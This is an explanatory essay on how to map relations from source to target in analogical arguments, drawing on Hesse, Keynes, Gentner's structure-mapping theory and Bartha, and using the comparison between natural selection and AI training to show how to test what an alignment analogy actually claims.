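# How to state what an analogy about AI claims: mapping relations from source to target

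## What an analogy asserts, and the names of its parts

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, and identifies ways in which they are alike. People reason by analogy when they treat known similarities as grounds for expecting a further one. Philosophers, scientists and lawyers have argued this way since antiquity. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, often do so too, partly because nobody has yet built the systems that worry them most.

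One of the best-known alignment analogies is that natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans want many other things, so an AI that engineers train toward one goal may end up wanting something else. The analogy is easy to follow but hard to check, because it doesn't specify what each part corresponds to in AI. Evolution presumably has some counterpart, but it might be the training program, the company that runs it, or the industry's habit of copying products that sold well. "Humans" might stand for one finished AI system or for a long line of successive versions. Reproduction might correspond to the score that the training program computes or to what the engineers hoped the score would measure, and those two differ in exactly the cases people worry about. Two readers can therefore accept the analogy and come away with different beliefs about AI.

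### Source, target and mapping

The source of an analogy is its better-known side, and the target is the side somebody wants to learn about. (Cognitive scientists often call the source the base, as the psychologist Gentner (2025) does in *Analogy*.) A mapping is a list that pairs items in the source with their counterparts in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) formally defines an analogy as a one-to-one mapping between the objects, properties, relations and functions of two domains, in which some items may be left unpaired. The one-to-one requirement rules out arguments that change their subject halfway through, such as one that pairs reproduction with the training score in the premise and with the engineers' hopes in the conclusion.

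An attribute is a property of a single thing, such as the dog being brown. A relation connects two or more things, as when the dog chases the cat or the cat climbs the tree. A higher-order relation connects relations to one another, as when the chase *causes* the climb. An analogous case is a police officer chasing a burglar, who escapes over a fence. The officer corresponds to the dog because both do the chasing, and the fence corresponds to the tree because both are the way out. The officer and the dog differ in color and number of legs, but these attributes don't matter to the analogy. Gentner defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. People seem to interpret analogies this way. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults tend to keep the relations and drop the attributes,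 and that they judge an analogy sounder when the two sides share a connected structure of relations.

Two people can use the same analogy to assert different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the old comparison between a father's relation to his children and a state's relation to its citizens. A monarchist who uses it probably has in mind that fathers command their children, while a defender of the welfare state can use it to mean that fathers provide for them.

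### Hesse's two columns

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) that an arguer should list the two sides of an analogy next to each other in a table. Her simplest example, which Bartha reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), considers whether humans live on the moon. The table shows that Earth and the moon are both spherical, and that Earth has an atmosphere but the moon has none. The entry for humans on Earth has a question mark next to it for the moon.

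The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same layout for a more famous argument. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and take their light from it, that several of them turn on an axis, and that some have moons. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too might hold living creatures. Reid also mentioned, in passing, that the planets lie at different distances from the sun and take different times to go round it. With Mars standing in for the rest, the argument looks like this:

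| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Status of the row |
|---|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun | known similarity |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis | known similarity |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity | known similarity |
| has a moon | has moons | known similarity, but only since 1877 |
| closer to the sun, shorter year | farther from the sun, longer year | known difference |
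| supports life | may support life | inferred |

Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations, which are read across a row, are the similarities and differences between an item in the source and its counterpart in the target. Vertical relations, which are read down a column, connect the features of one domain to each other, usually as cause and effect. For example, that Earth and Mars both rotate is a horizontal relation. If Earth's rotation helps keep it habitable by spreading the sun's heat over its surface, that is a vertical relation in the Earth column.

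Reid's argument has many horizontal relations but few vertical ones. Every similarity in the table could hold and Mars could still be lifeless if life on Earth depends on something the table omits, such as lasting liquid water. A long list of similarities is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Hesse made causal vertical relations one of her conditions for an acceptable argument.

### Positive, negative and neutral

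The status column records whether a feature belongs to the positive, negative or neutral analogy. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities. The negative analogy is the set of known differences, including both features that only the source has and features that only the target has. Features that only the target has are easy to forget, because someone working through the source's features will never come across them. The neutral analogy is the set of source features whose counterpart in the target nobody yet knows. In the comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls, a stock example in the philosophy of science, mass belongs to the positive analogy and colour to the negative. Whether molecules scatter off one another as billiard balls do was once a neutral question.

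As knowledge grows, rows can move from the neutral analogy to the positive or the negative. The moons of Mars belonged to the neutral analogy when Reid was writing, because no astronomer saw them until 1877. They then became part of the positive analogy, though they added little support for the idea of life on Mars. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early success of Niels Bohr's model of the atom established positive analogies with real hydrogen, but the neutral analogies then turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron.

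The feature being inferred, which is life in Reid's case, starts out as one of the neutral rows. Philosophers call it the hypothetical analogy when it is the row under discussion. Cognitive scientists have a more useful term, candidate inference, for a claim about the target that someone reaches by completing the structure the target shares with the source. The claim is a candidate because the comparison leaves open whether it is true.

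This vocabulary comes from Keynes and Hesse, and reference works sometimes confuse their contributions. The economist Keynes (1921), in *The Nature of Argument by Analogy*, defined the positive and the negative analogy and distinguished the known part of each from the total that complete knowledge would reveal. Hesse added the table, the horizontal and vertical relations, and a third category, the neutral analogy, for what lies between Keynes's known and total analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "neutral analogy" among Keynes's terms, but Bartha presents the threefold division as Hesse's, and Keynes himself defined only two categories.

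The difference between them goes beyond labels. Keynes was asking how several examined cases support a generalisation. Suppose a drug relieves pain in rats, rabbits and dogs. The more those animals differ, the less likely it is that the effect depends on some peculiarity they share, so Keynes counted a larger negative analogy among the examined cases as a strength. In an argument from one source to one target, a difference between the two can only weaken the inference or leave it unchanged. Somebody who compares AI with evolution, and then adds childhood learning and animal breeding as further sources, is making partly Keynes's kind of argument. They may reasonably welcome differences among the three sources, but a difference between all three and AI still cannot strengthen the inference.

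### Two things an analogy can be for

Reid's phrase "not unreasonable to think" is vague about how much the comparison is supposed to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy's conclusion might be plausible.

In the probabilistic sense, the similarities make the conclusion more likely to some degree. John Stuart Mill held a strong version of this view, that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds to the probability. In the modal sense, the arguer claims only that there is enough reason to take the hypothesis seriously and investigate it. This sense has no degrees, because the hypothesis either passes an initial screening or doesn't.

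Joseph Priestley's work on electricity is a clear example of the modal sense. In 1769 Priestley reasoned that because there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, and gravity, which follows an inverse-square law, also vanishes inside a hollow shell of uniform density, electrical force might follow an inverse-square law too. Many other laws were compatible with what people then knew, and the analogy gave a reason to test this one. Darwin's use of domestic breeding to support natural selection is harder to classify, because he offered a small probability as a reason to investigate. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and he proposed to find out whether it explained a large number of facts.

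An analogy can be worth investigating and still be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the lines in atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy was a fair reason to look for those patterns, but it would have been a poor reason to announce, before looking, that atoms vibrate like tuning forks. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

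It matters which conclusion someone is defending, because the same evidence can affect each differently. A new difference between source and target may make a hypothesis much less probable but still leave it worth an experiment. A sixth similarity may raise the probability slightly but do nothing for a hypothesis that had already passed the screening. The scope of the conclusion matters too. Keynes showed that a generalisation has a lower initial probability when its conclusion includes more, so "Mars may have living things of some kind" needs less support than "Mars has people".

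People put the evolution analogy to both uses, often without saying which. It needs fairly little support as a reason to check whether trained systems pick up goals that nobody intended. Someone who cites it to justify 90% confidence that trained systems will pick up such goals needs much more, including an explanation of why the causes at work in the source should also operate in the target.

### The target's own vocabulary

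We need a few technical terms to fill in the AI column. In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. This sense is mostly unrelated to the philosopher's, in which billiard balls are a "model" of a gas. A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next.

Training sets the weights, which typically start out random. The training program runs the model on examples and computes a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the model did. In the first phase of training a language model, the examples are mostly existing text, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability was *p*, the loss for the word is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

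Gradient descent is the usual method for bringing the loss down. For every weight, the program works out how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new *w* = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *L*(*w*) is the loss, ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of slopes (one for each weight), and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this many times, on fresh batches of examples.

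Most current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the training program gives the model's behaviour a score, called the reward. The score might depend on whether code passed its tests, or whether a human rater preferred one answer to another. The updates make highly scored behaviour more likely. The training program uses both loss and reward to change the weights, but it doesn't follow from their definitions that the model wants either. Anyone who writes "the model's goal is reward" in a mapping is assuming a conclusion that needs its own argument.

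Deployment is the stage at which people use the finished model. The weights normally stay fixed while it answers, but the model can still learn from the text it is given. If a user gives it five invented words with their meanings, it can use them correctly in its next reply. This is called in-context learning, and its effects disappear when the conversation ends unless another part of the system has saved them.

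So "learning", applied to an AI model, can refer to two different processes, one that changes the weights and one that does not. The source of the evolution analogy also contains two processes, since natural selection changes genomes over generations and a person learns during their lifetime. Anyone who completes that table has to decide which AI process to match with which biological one, and the people who have tried disagree.

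## How structure-mapping theory matches two cases

People usually work out which item corresponds to which without effort. Gentner and Markman borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Shelley says she is going to pay for her beer, and Tim, who has been drinking Coke, replies "Me, too". Tim means that he will pay for his Coke, which plays the same part in his situation as the beer does in Shelley's. He doesn't mean that he will pay for her beer or for a beer of his own.

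Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed rules that would produce pairings like this one. The rules describe how people interpret an analogy, but someone writing out a mapping can also follow them as a procedure. Gentner argued that an analogy doesn't get better just because the two sides share more features. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both are often cylindrical, but the comparison would be just as good with a square battery. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 is much closer to 2 than to 200.

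### Which facts carry over

The theory represents what somebody knows about each side as a set of predicates, which are statements with slots for things. An attribute such as LARGE(x) has one slot, and a relation such as COLLIDE(x, y) has two or more. A higher-order relation has other statements in its slots, as in CAUSE(COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)). If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are things in the source and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are their counterparts in the target, Gentner's rules are:

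- Drop attributes: A(*b*₁) does not become A(*t*₁).
- Try to keep relations: R(*b*₁, *b*₂) becomes R(*t*₁, *t*₂).
- Among the relations, choose those that a higher-order relation ties together: R′(R₁(*b*₁, *b*₂), R₂(*b*₂, *b*₃)) becomes R′(R₁(*t*₁, *t*₂), R₂(*t*₂, *t*₃)).

Some attributes are implicit comparisons. A large mouse, for example, is large only for a mouse. Gentner counts a comparison as a relation only if both things compared belong to the case under discussion. By that standard, "the model is very capable" is an attribute, and "the model is more capable than the people checking its work" is a relation.

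The third rule is the systematicity principle. Gentner's main illustration is the old comparison of the atom with the solar system. The sun is hotter than a planet and also more massive than a planet. These two facts have the same form, yet people carry only the second over to the nucleus and the electron. The reason is that mass belongs to a system of connected facts:

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / R² = *m*₁*a*₁ = *m*₂*a*₂

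Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their accelerations, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would go round the planet. The equations don't include temperature, so a colder sun would hold its planets just as well. The classical equations for the atom have the same form, with electric charges in place of masses in the expression for the force.

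Two further rules keep the pairings consistent. Gentner and Forbus (2025) explain them with a short analogy: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Parallel connectivity requires that when two relations match, the things in corresponding slots also match. The two chases match, so Fido goes with Fluffy (the chasers) and Fluffy goes with Squeaky (the chased). One-to-one correspondence then rules out pairing Fluffy with Fluffy, even though they are the same animal. If somebody adds that Fluffy hid because Fido was chasing her, the candidate inference is that Squeaky hid too.

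The relations themselves have to be the same, or nearly. Gentner argued in 1983 that a looser requirement leads to a regress. If two relations only had to be similar, the theory would have to explain what makes them similar, and then explain that in turn. The later version of the theory is more flexible and lets "Fido raced around after Fluffy" match "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" if the reader redescribes both as pursuing. The redescription has to preserve some core of identical meaning, and a careless one can be too general. Almost any two processes match if "changes things over time" counts as the shared relation, so an arguer should write down the shared relation and check that it still has the content the argument needs.

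None of these rules refers to the subject matter. Suppose somebody is told that heat is like water, to explain why a warm house cools in winter. They know that a vessel can hold water and have a lid on top, and that puncturing a vessel causes the water to run out. People carry over the fact about puncturing. Gentner could have got this result with a rule favouring causes, but that would have excluded analogies based on spatial or mathematical relations. She relied instead on the fact that causal knowledge usually has more layers of structure. She also kept plausibility out of the rules, so that an analogy could lead to a conclusion the listener didn't expect or even believe. Whether a deep shared structure makes a conclusion credible is a separate question.

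### Water flow and heat flow, step by step

In 1986 Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the structure-mapping engine. Gentner and Forbus go through it with an analogy between water and heat. In the source, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial, and the pressure is higher in the beaker. In the target, a metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. The program receives five statements about the water:

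- GREATER(PRES(beaker), PRES(vial))
- FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe)
- CAUSE(GREATER(PRES(beaker), PRES(vial)), FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe))
- GREATER(DIAM(beaker), DIAM(vial))
- LIQUID(water)

It receives only three about the heat:

- GREATER(TEMP(coffee), TEMP(ice cube))
- FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar)
- LIQUID(coffee)

PRES, DIAM and TEMP stand for pressure, diameter and temperature. The target has no CAUSE statement. It represents someone who knows that the coffee is warmer than the ice cube and that heat flows between them, but doesn't know that the temperature difference causes the flow.

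The first stage pairs each statement with every statement on the other side that has the same predicate, without checking whether the pairs are compatible. FLOW pairs with FLOW and LIQUID with LIQUID. GREATER appears twice on the water side, so the temperature difference pairs with both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. Parallel connectivity then pairs the arguments that hold the same positions in matched statements, which is how pressure comes to correspond to temperature even though the two words have nothing in common.

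The second stage groups the pairs into internally consistent clusters, which Gentner and Forbus call kernels. The program scores each kernel by how many predicates it contains and how deep its structure is.

| Kernel | Things it pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pressure difference with temperature difference, and water flow with heat flow | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 0.98 |
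| diameter difference with temperature difference | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 0.02 |
| water being liquid with coffee being liquid | water–coffee | 0.0004 |

Taken alone, the diameter match is as good as the pressure match. Both pair one GREATER relation with another, the beaker with the coffee, and the vial with the ice cube. The pressure match is better overall because the CAUSE statement links the pressure difference to the flow, which has a counterpart in the target, while the diameter difference isn't linked to anything.

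The third stage starts from the best kernel and adds any others that fit with it. Neither of the other two does. The diameter kernel needs the temperature difference, which already has a partner, and the liquid kernel would pair water with coffee when water already corresponds to heat. The program then looks for source statements that are connected to the winning match but have no counterpart. There is one, the CAUSE statement. Replacing each item in it by its partner gives

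CAUSE(GREATER(TEMP(coffee), TEMP(ice cube)), FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar))

In words, the candidate inference is that the heat flows because the coffee is warmer than the ice cube. The inference is true, but it has to be checked outside the program.

Without the CAUSE statement on the water side, the pressure and diameter matches would tie, and there would be nothing left to infer.

In the second and third stages, the program merges kernels greedily, starting from the highest score, because the time needed to find the best match between two large structures generally grows exponentially with their size. This is fast, but it may miss the best overall mapping. A person who fixes the most obvious pairing first and fits everything else around it runs the same risk.

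### Differences that line up

Aligning the two cases also divides their differences into two kinds. An alignable difference is between things that play the same part in the shared structure, like pressure and temperature in the example above. A non-alignable difference is a feature of one case that has no counterpart in the other.

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) give an example from climate education. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is like water in a bathtub, because the level rises as long as more flows in than drains out. A bathtub responds to its taps within minutes, but the atmosphere takes decades to respond to a change in emissions. That difference is alignable, and it matters a great deal to anyone deciding when to cut emissions. People also put bubble bath in bathtubs, but the analogy isn't weakened by the lack of anything corresponding to it in the atmosphere.

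People find alignable differences much easier to think of. Gentner and Markman report an experiment in which participants had five minutes to write one difference for as many of 40 word pairs as they could. Half the pairs were similar, like *hotel* and *motel*, and half were dissimilar, like *magazine* and *kitten*. Participants listed an average of 11.4 differences for similar pairs and 5.9 for dissimilar ones, even though dissimilar pairs differ in more ways. Nearly all of the gap came from alignable differences, which averaged 9.0 for similar pairs and 3.9 for dissimilar ones.

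These results suggest a second reason why people forget features that only the target has when they list the negative analogy. Such a feature leaves the source's cell in its row empty, and people think of these differences less readily than alignable ones, which fill both cells.

### Experiments on mapping

In *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, Clement and Gentner (1989; journal version 1991) tested the systematicity principle on people. They invented their subject matter so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One passage described the Tams, creatures that grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has exhausted the minerals in one spot and has to move. A grown Tam also can't function on a new rock, because its underbelly has adapted to the old one. A second passage described robots that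 gather data on planets with probes. The robots also sometimes stop using their probes and can't function on a new planet, but only one of these facts has the same cause as it does for the Tams. In one version, the robots stop because they have exhausted the data in one place, and they can't change planets because their probes wouldn't survive the flight. In the other, they stop because their computers overheat, and they can't change planets because their probes have adapted to the old one.

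In the first experiment, 24 students read both passages of four such analogies and rated, from 1 to 7, how well each fact supported the comparison. Facts with a matching cause averaged 6.28 and the others 4.88, although both facts matched equally well on their own. When the students had to choose, they picked the fact with the matching cause 76 times out of 96. Another 24 students read only the target passages and rated how important each fact was. They rated the two kinds almost equally, at 5.22 and 5.31, so the effect came from the comparison, not from one fact being more striking.

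The second experiment is closer to how people argue from analogies. Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the target passage and asked students to predict something new about it. Among the 16 students who had read both passages, 53% of predictions were the fact whose cause appeared in both passages, and 12% were the other fact. Students who had read only the target predicted each fact 12% of the time. In a third experiment, students had to work from their memory of the source, and the figures were 53% and 22%.

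One of the three analogies in the memory experiment was an exception and showed no effect. When tested on its source passage, 42% of the students had made an error, almost always about a cause. People also sometimes supply a missing piece of the target to complete an analogy they already accept. In the first experiment, some students who chose the "wrong" fact justified it with a cause that the passage didn't contain. They had read the robots as specialised for one planet, which made the source and target match.

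The direction of a comparison also matters. In *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, Bowdle and Gentner (1997) gave 48 students 18 pairs of short stories and asked whether they preferred "Story A is like Story B" or the reverse. In one pair, each story is about a monk who spills his dinner and begins a fast. One story explains that the monk regards wasting food as a sin, while in the other that explanation is missing, replaced or scrambled. Students preferred the more coherent story as the source 76% of the time. In a second experiment, the preference was 78% when the two stories could be aligned and 58% when they came from unrelated pairs. Adding two irrelevant sentences to a story made no difference, but adding two that interrupted the causal flow of the coherent story cut the preference from 71% to 54%. In further experiments, people drew more inferences when the coherent story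 was the source.

Bowdle and Gentner's explanation is that people prefer the more informative direction of comparison, from the side with more connected structure to the side with less. Evolution is an attractive source for arguments about AI because biologists have a long, well-connected causal account of it. But people can draw inferences from a detailed source whether or not the target works the same way.

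Gentner and Forbus also describe an experiment, published by Phillip Wolff and Gentner in 2011, on the order in which people carry out these steps. Participants saw metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers", or the same metaphors reversed, and judged whether they were comprehensible. When they had to answer within 500 milliseconds, they accepted the reversed version as often as the original. They were already processing meaning by then, since they rejected scrambled sentences and accepted literally true ones. At 1,600 milliseconds they strongly preferred the original direction. This fits the program's sequence, which first aligns the two sides symmetrically and then projects inferences from source to target. The materials were single sentences, so the timings don't transfer to a long argument.

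### Rival accounts

According to Gentner, the main alternative to structure-mapping theory began with the psychologist Keith Holyoak, who in 1985 defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard developed this into a theory with three constraints: consistent structure, similarity in meaning between the paired items, and the purpose of the person making the analogy. Their program, published in 1989, is a network with a node for each possible pairing. Compatible pairings strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other until the network settles. No constraint is absolute, so a pairing that violates one-to-one correspondence can remain if it has enough other support.

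There is good evidence that people's goals affect which mapping they choose. Gentner and Smith cite a 1996 study by Barbara Spellman and Holyoak in which people who could map an analogy in two ways chose the mapping that served their goals. Structure-mapping theorists accept that goals influence how a person describes the two cases beforehand and which inferences they keep afterwards, but not the matching itself. Clement and Gentner's results show that structure can guide people's choices when no practical goal favours either fact. The two sets of findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about the stage at which goals have their effect. On either view, two people with different goals may map the same AI analogy differently, with both mappings consistent with its structure.

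Copycat, a program that Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter published in 1990, poses a more fundamental challenge. It solves puzzles such as what *iijjkk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Replacing only the last letter gives *iijjkl*, but most people find *iijjll* more satisfying, because it treats each pair of letters as a unit. Nothing in *abc* suggests grouping letters in pairs, and the grouping becomes useful only when somebody compares the two strings. Copycat therefore builds and revises its descriptions while it is comparing, whereas the structure-mapping engine starts from existing descriptions. Structure-mapping theory does allow some revision, since it can replace two aligned relations with a more abstract one that covers both. But Hofstadter and Mitchell are right that with unfamiliar targets, much of the difficulty is in choosing the description. Their evidence is limited,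 though, because Copycat works only on strings of letters.

The third dispute is about causes that prevent an effect. Hee Seung Lee and Holyoak (2008) described a fictional animal with two features that tend to produce an effect, one feature that tends to prevent it, and the effect itself. They then asked people how similar a second animal was to the first and how likely it was to show the effect. People rated the second animal most similar when it had all three causal features, but thought the effect most likely when it had the two productive features and lacked the preventive one. So sharing more structure does not always make an inference stronger. Lee and Holyoak concluded that theories of analogy need to include a model of causation.

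*Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems* (Myers and Gentner, 2017) sets out the reply. Colhoun and Gentner (2009) had pointed out that such an analogy supports several inferences, including that each feature has the same causal role in the second animal. When they asked about all of these inferences, participants were indeed more confident when the animals were more similar. On this view, people first map the causal links onto the target, then use ordinary causal reasoning to judge whether the effect will occur there.

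Myers and Gentner tested the idea with 32 students. The target animal always had one productive and one preventive feature. In one condition, the source animal showed the effect despite having two preventive features and only one productive feature, so the productive one had to be stronger. In the other, it had two productive features and one preventive feature, so students could infer little about the strength of any single feature. Students expected the effect in 62 out of 100 target animals in the first condition and 47 in the second. When a new preventive feature replaced the familiar one in the target, the first condition's estimate fell from 62 to 49.

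These results fit the idea that people carry over the relation "stronger than", but they don't settle the dispute. In the first comparison, students could have reasoned that the target had lost a preventive feature in one condition and a productive feature in the other. Myers and Gentner mention a similar explanation but set it aside as less simple. In the second comparison, a new preventive feature might be stronger than the old one, which would justify lower confidence under any theory. Both sides agree that the number of matching rows in a written mapping doesn't measure the probability of the conclusion, because a matching row can describe something that prevents the predicted outcome.

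### Coding the match into the cases

The structure-mapping engine found the right answer about heat because someone gave it the right eight statements. Critics, including Hofstadter, have long objected that the person who writes the descriptions does the difficult part and can build in the match unintentionally. In the water example, the coder chose which facts to include and used the same predicate, FLOW, for water and heat. This treats heat as something that travels from place to place. If the coder had described heat as molecules jostling their neighbours, there would have been no FLOW to match. A false statement about the source can also go unnoticed. If the coder thought that water leaves the beaker because the beaker is *wider*, they would attach CAUSE to the diameters, and the program would then pair diameter with temperature and produce the same true conclusion about heat.

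Gentner and Forbus answer that hand-coding was mostly confined to the early research. Over the past two decades, the program has usually worked on descriptions that other systems produced independently. Their best example is CogSketch, which takes drawings as input and automatically computes which shapes are above, inside or touching which others. It also breaks shapes into edges and groups them. When the structure-mapping engine compared these descriptions, the combined system scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern. CogSketch uses the same kind of description for several other visual tasks, so its designers can't have tailored the descriptions to one set of answers.

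This is a good answer for visual puzzles, though even there people supply some of the vocabulary. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) explains that CogSketch labels drawn objects with concepts from an existing catalogue. But any two people would see relations like "above" and "inside" in the same drawing. They would find it much harder to agree on whether natural selection "wants" anything, or whether training "selects" a model in the same sense that a harsh winter selects thick fur. CogSketch's success with shapes is therefore little evidence that a coder would describe those cases fairly.

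This is not a problem for structure-mapping as a theory of psychology. Gentner and Forbus intend the predicates to represent how a particular person construes a situation, and they expect construals to vary between people. In an argument, though, people often dispute the construal itself. Someone who writes SELECTS in both columns of an AI mapping has to be able to say, for each column separately, what selects what, from which alternatives and by what means. If the two answers differ, the match came from using the same word for different relations.

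## Deciding which relations matter to the conclusion

Even when both columns describe the same relation, that relation may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this in 1964 by comparing swans that have the same colour with line segments that are congruent, meaning equal in length. Every swan matches itself in colour, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Congruence has the same three properties. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but the shared properties give us no reason to expect congruent line segments to be found in groups.

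The conclusion is absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example to argue against any rule that only counts similarities and differences. Such a rule would give the swan argument some support, even though the argument deserves none. A better rule would have to ignore irrelevant similarities, but relevance depends on the subject matter, and nobody has found a formula for it.

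Gentner's matching rules might exclude the swans, because having the same colour and having the same length are different relations. But somebody could redescribe both as "is the same in some respect as", and the match would then look quite systematic. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, repeat a related objection from the psychologist Lance Rips. In the solar system, the sun's greater mass and its attraction *cause* the planet to revolve around it. If we replace CAUSE with AND, the statement keeps its layers but no longer gives much reason to expect the same behaviour in an atom. Myers and Gentner answer that structure-mapping theory distinguishes relations that constrain what they connect, such as *cause* and *prevent*, from those that don't, such as *and*. That answers Rips's example but doesn't help when the matching relation is *prevent*.

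### When a closer match weakens the conclusion

In 1993 Christopher McKay used the microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes in an analogy for life on Mars. The lakes match present-day Mars more closely than the Mars of about 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. This extra match makes the analogy with present-day Mars more systematic, because cold is part of the causal structure that determines whether anything can live there. But cold tends to prevent life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate, which shows that greater systematicity doesn't always mean stronger support.

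The cold is relevant to the argument. Microbes survive in the lakes, so whatever sustains them there can outweigh the cold, which removes one reason for dismissing present-day Mars. But their survival doesn't make a cold planet more promising than a warm one.

In *Inference processes in causal analogies*, Colhoun and Gentner (2009) repeated Lee and Holyoak's experiment on fictional animals and found the same pattern. Adding the preventive feature to a target that already shared the two productive features raised the average similarity rating from 6.35 to 7.53 but lowered the rated likelihood of the effect from 89.4 to 74.4.

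They reply that an analogy's strength should cover all the inferences it suggests. Their evidence comes from 22 other students, who accepted 81% of a list of possible inferences when the target had the preventive feature and 54% when it didn't. But the whole gap comes from items about the preventive feature itself. When the target lacked it, almost nobody accepted that the animal had the feature, or that the feature would tend to prevent the effect. On the three remaining items, the average was 81% when the target had the feature and slightly higher, 85%, for the less similar animal that lacked it. In any case, the other inferences an analogy suggests don't support an argument for one particular conclusion.

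The same row can also affect the conclusion differently when the question changes. Holyoak and colleagues distinguish predicting an effect from working back to its causes. Cold makes life on Mars less likely, but if a probe found living microbes there, the cold would be a reason to suspect that another cause, perhaps a source of heat, was keeping them alive.

Attributes can matter too, although the matching rules drop them. Archaeologists at Neolithic sites in Greece have found clay models of single female legs, made in pairs and later broken apart. Holyoak and colleagues report that the best clue to their purpose comes from other cultures, such as feudal China, where a master and vassal would break a piece of jade in two to mark a contract and each keep half. The look of the objects is part of the evidence because the purpose explains the form. People could later use the two halves of one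 object to prove who made the agreement.

### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse tried to state general conditions for an acceptable analogical argument. She required that the two cases share observable similarities, that the vertical relations be causal, and that the known differences not include any essential feature of the source.

Hesse called observable similarities *material analogy*. For example, people noticed that echoes are like reflections long before they had theories of sound and light. In a merely *formal* analogy, the two sides satisfy the same equations. Her example was a vibrating elliptical membrane and an acrobat keeping balance, which both obey an equation named after the mathematician Émile Mathieu. She thought this analogy useless for prediction because the corresponding terms aren't alike. The swan example shows why someone might require them to be alike, since swans resemble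 line segments only formally.

But the condition excludes a lot of good science. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. The shared form of these equations is enough to calculate one system's behaviour from measurements of the other, whether or not electricity resembles water. It is also hard to say what counts as observable. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that Hesse's own comparison of pitch with colour needs numerical measures of both, and those measures depend on wave theories.

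The causal condition does better. It rejects the swan argument, because the formal properties of "has the same colour as" don't make swans gather. But it would also have rejected a good argument that Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he wanted to know whether it would also attract lightning. He didn't know of any causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made", and pointed rods do attract lightning.

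A causal link also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. One of Norton's examples is the gills of fish, which are causally connected with living underwater. Whales also live underwater, but they breathe air.

The history of heat is the best case for Hesse's third condition. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists found that heat flows from hotter to colder regions much as a fluid flows, and many concluded that heat was a substance that nothing could create or destroy. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into mechanical work and back, so the amount of heat isn't conserved. Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

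This seems too sweeping, because Hesse judged differences by their importance to the analogy as a whole, when what matters is whether a given conclusion depends on them. A steam engine takes heat from a boiler and releases some to a condenser. Anyone who treats heat as a conserved fluid will wrongly predict that the same amount comes out as went in, when some of it has become work. But the analogy between water and coffee in the previous section concludes only that heat flows *because* one thing is warmer than another, which doesn't depend on conservation and is still true.

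### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha's articulation model, which he describes in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), centres on this dependence. The arguer begins with the source alone and says how its known features are connected with the feature to be inferred. The connection can be a cause, a proof, a function or a statistical correlation, so the model doesn't exclude mathematicians' analogies or Franklin's from the start. The features essential to that connection are the critical features. The arguer then looks for their counterparts in the target.

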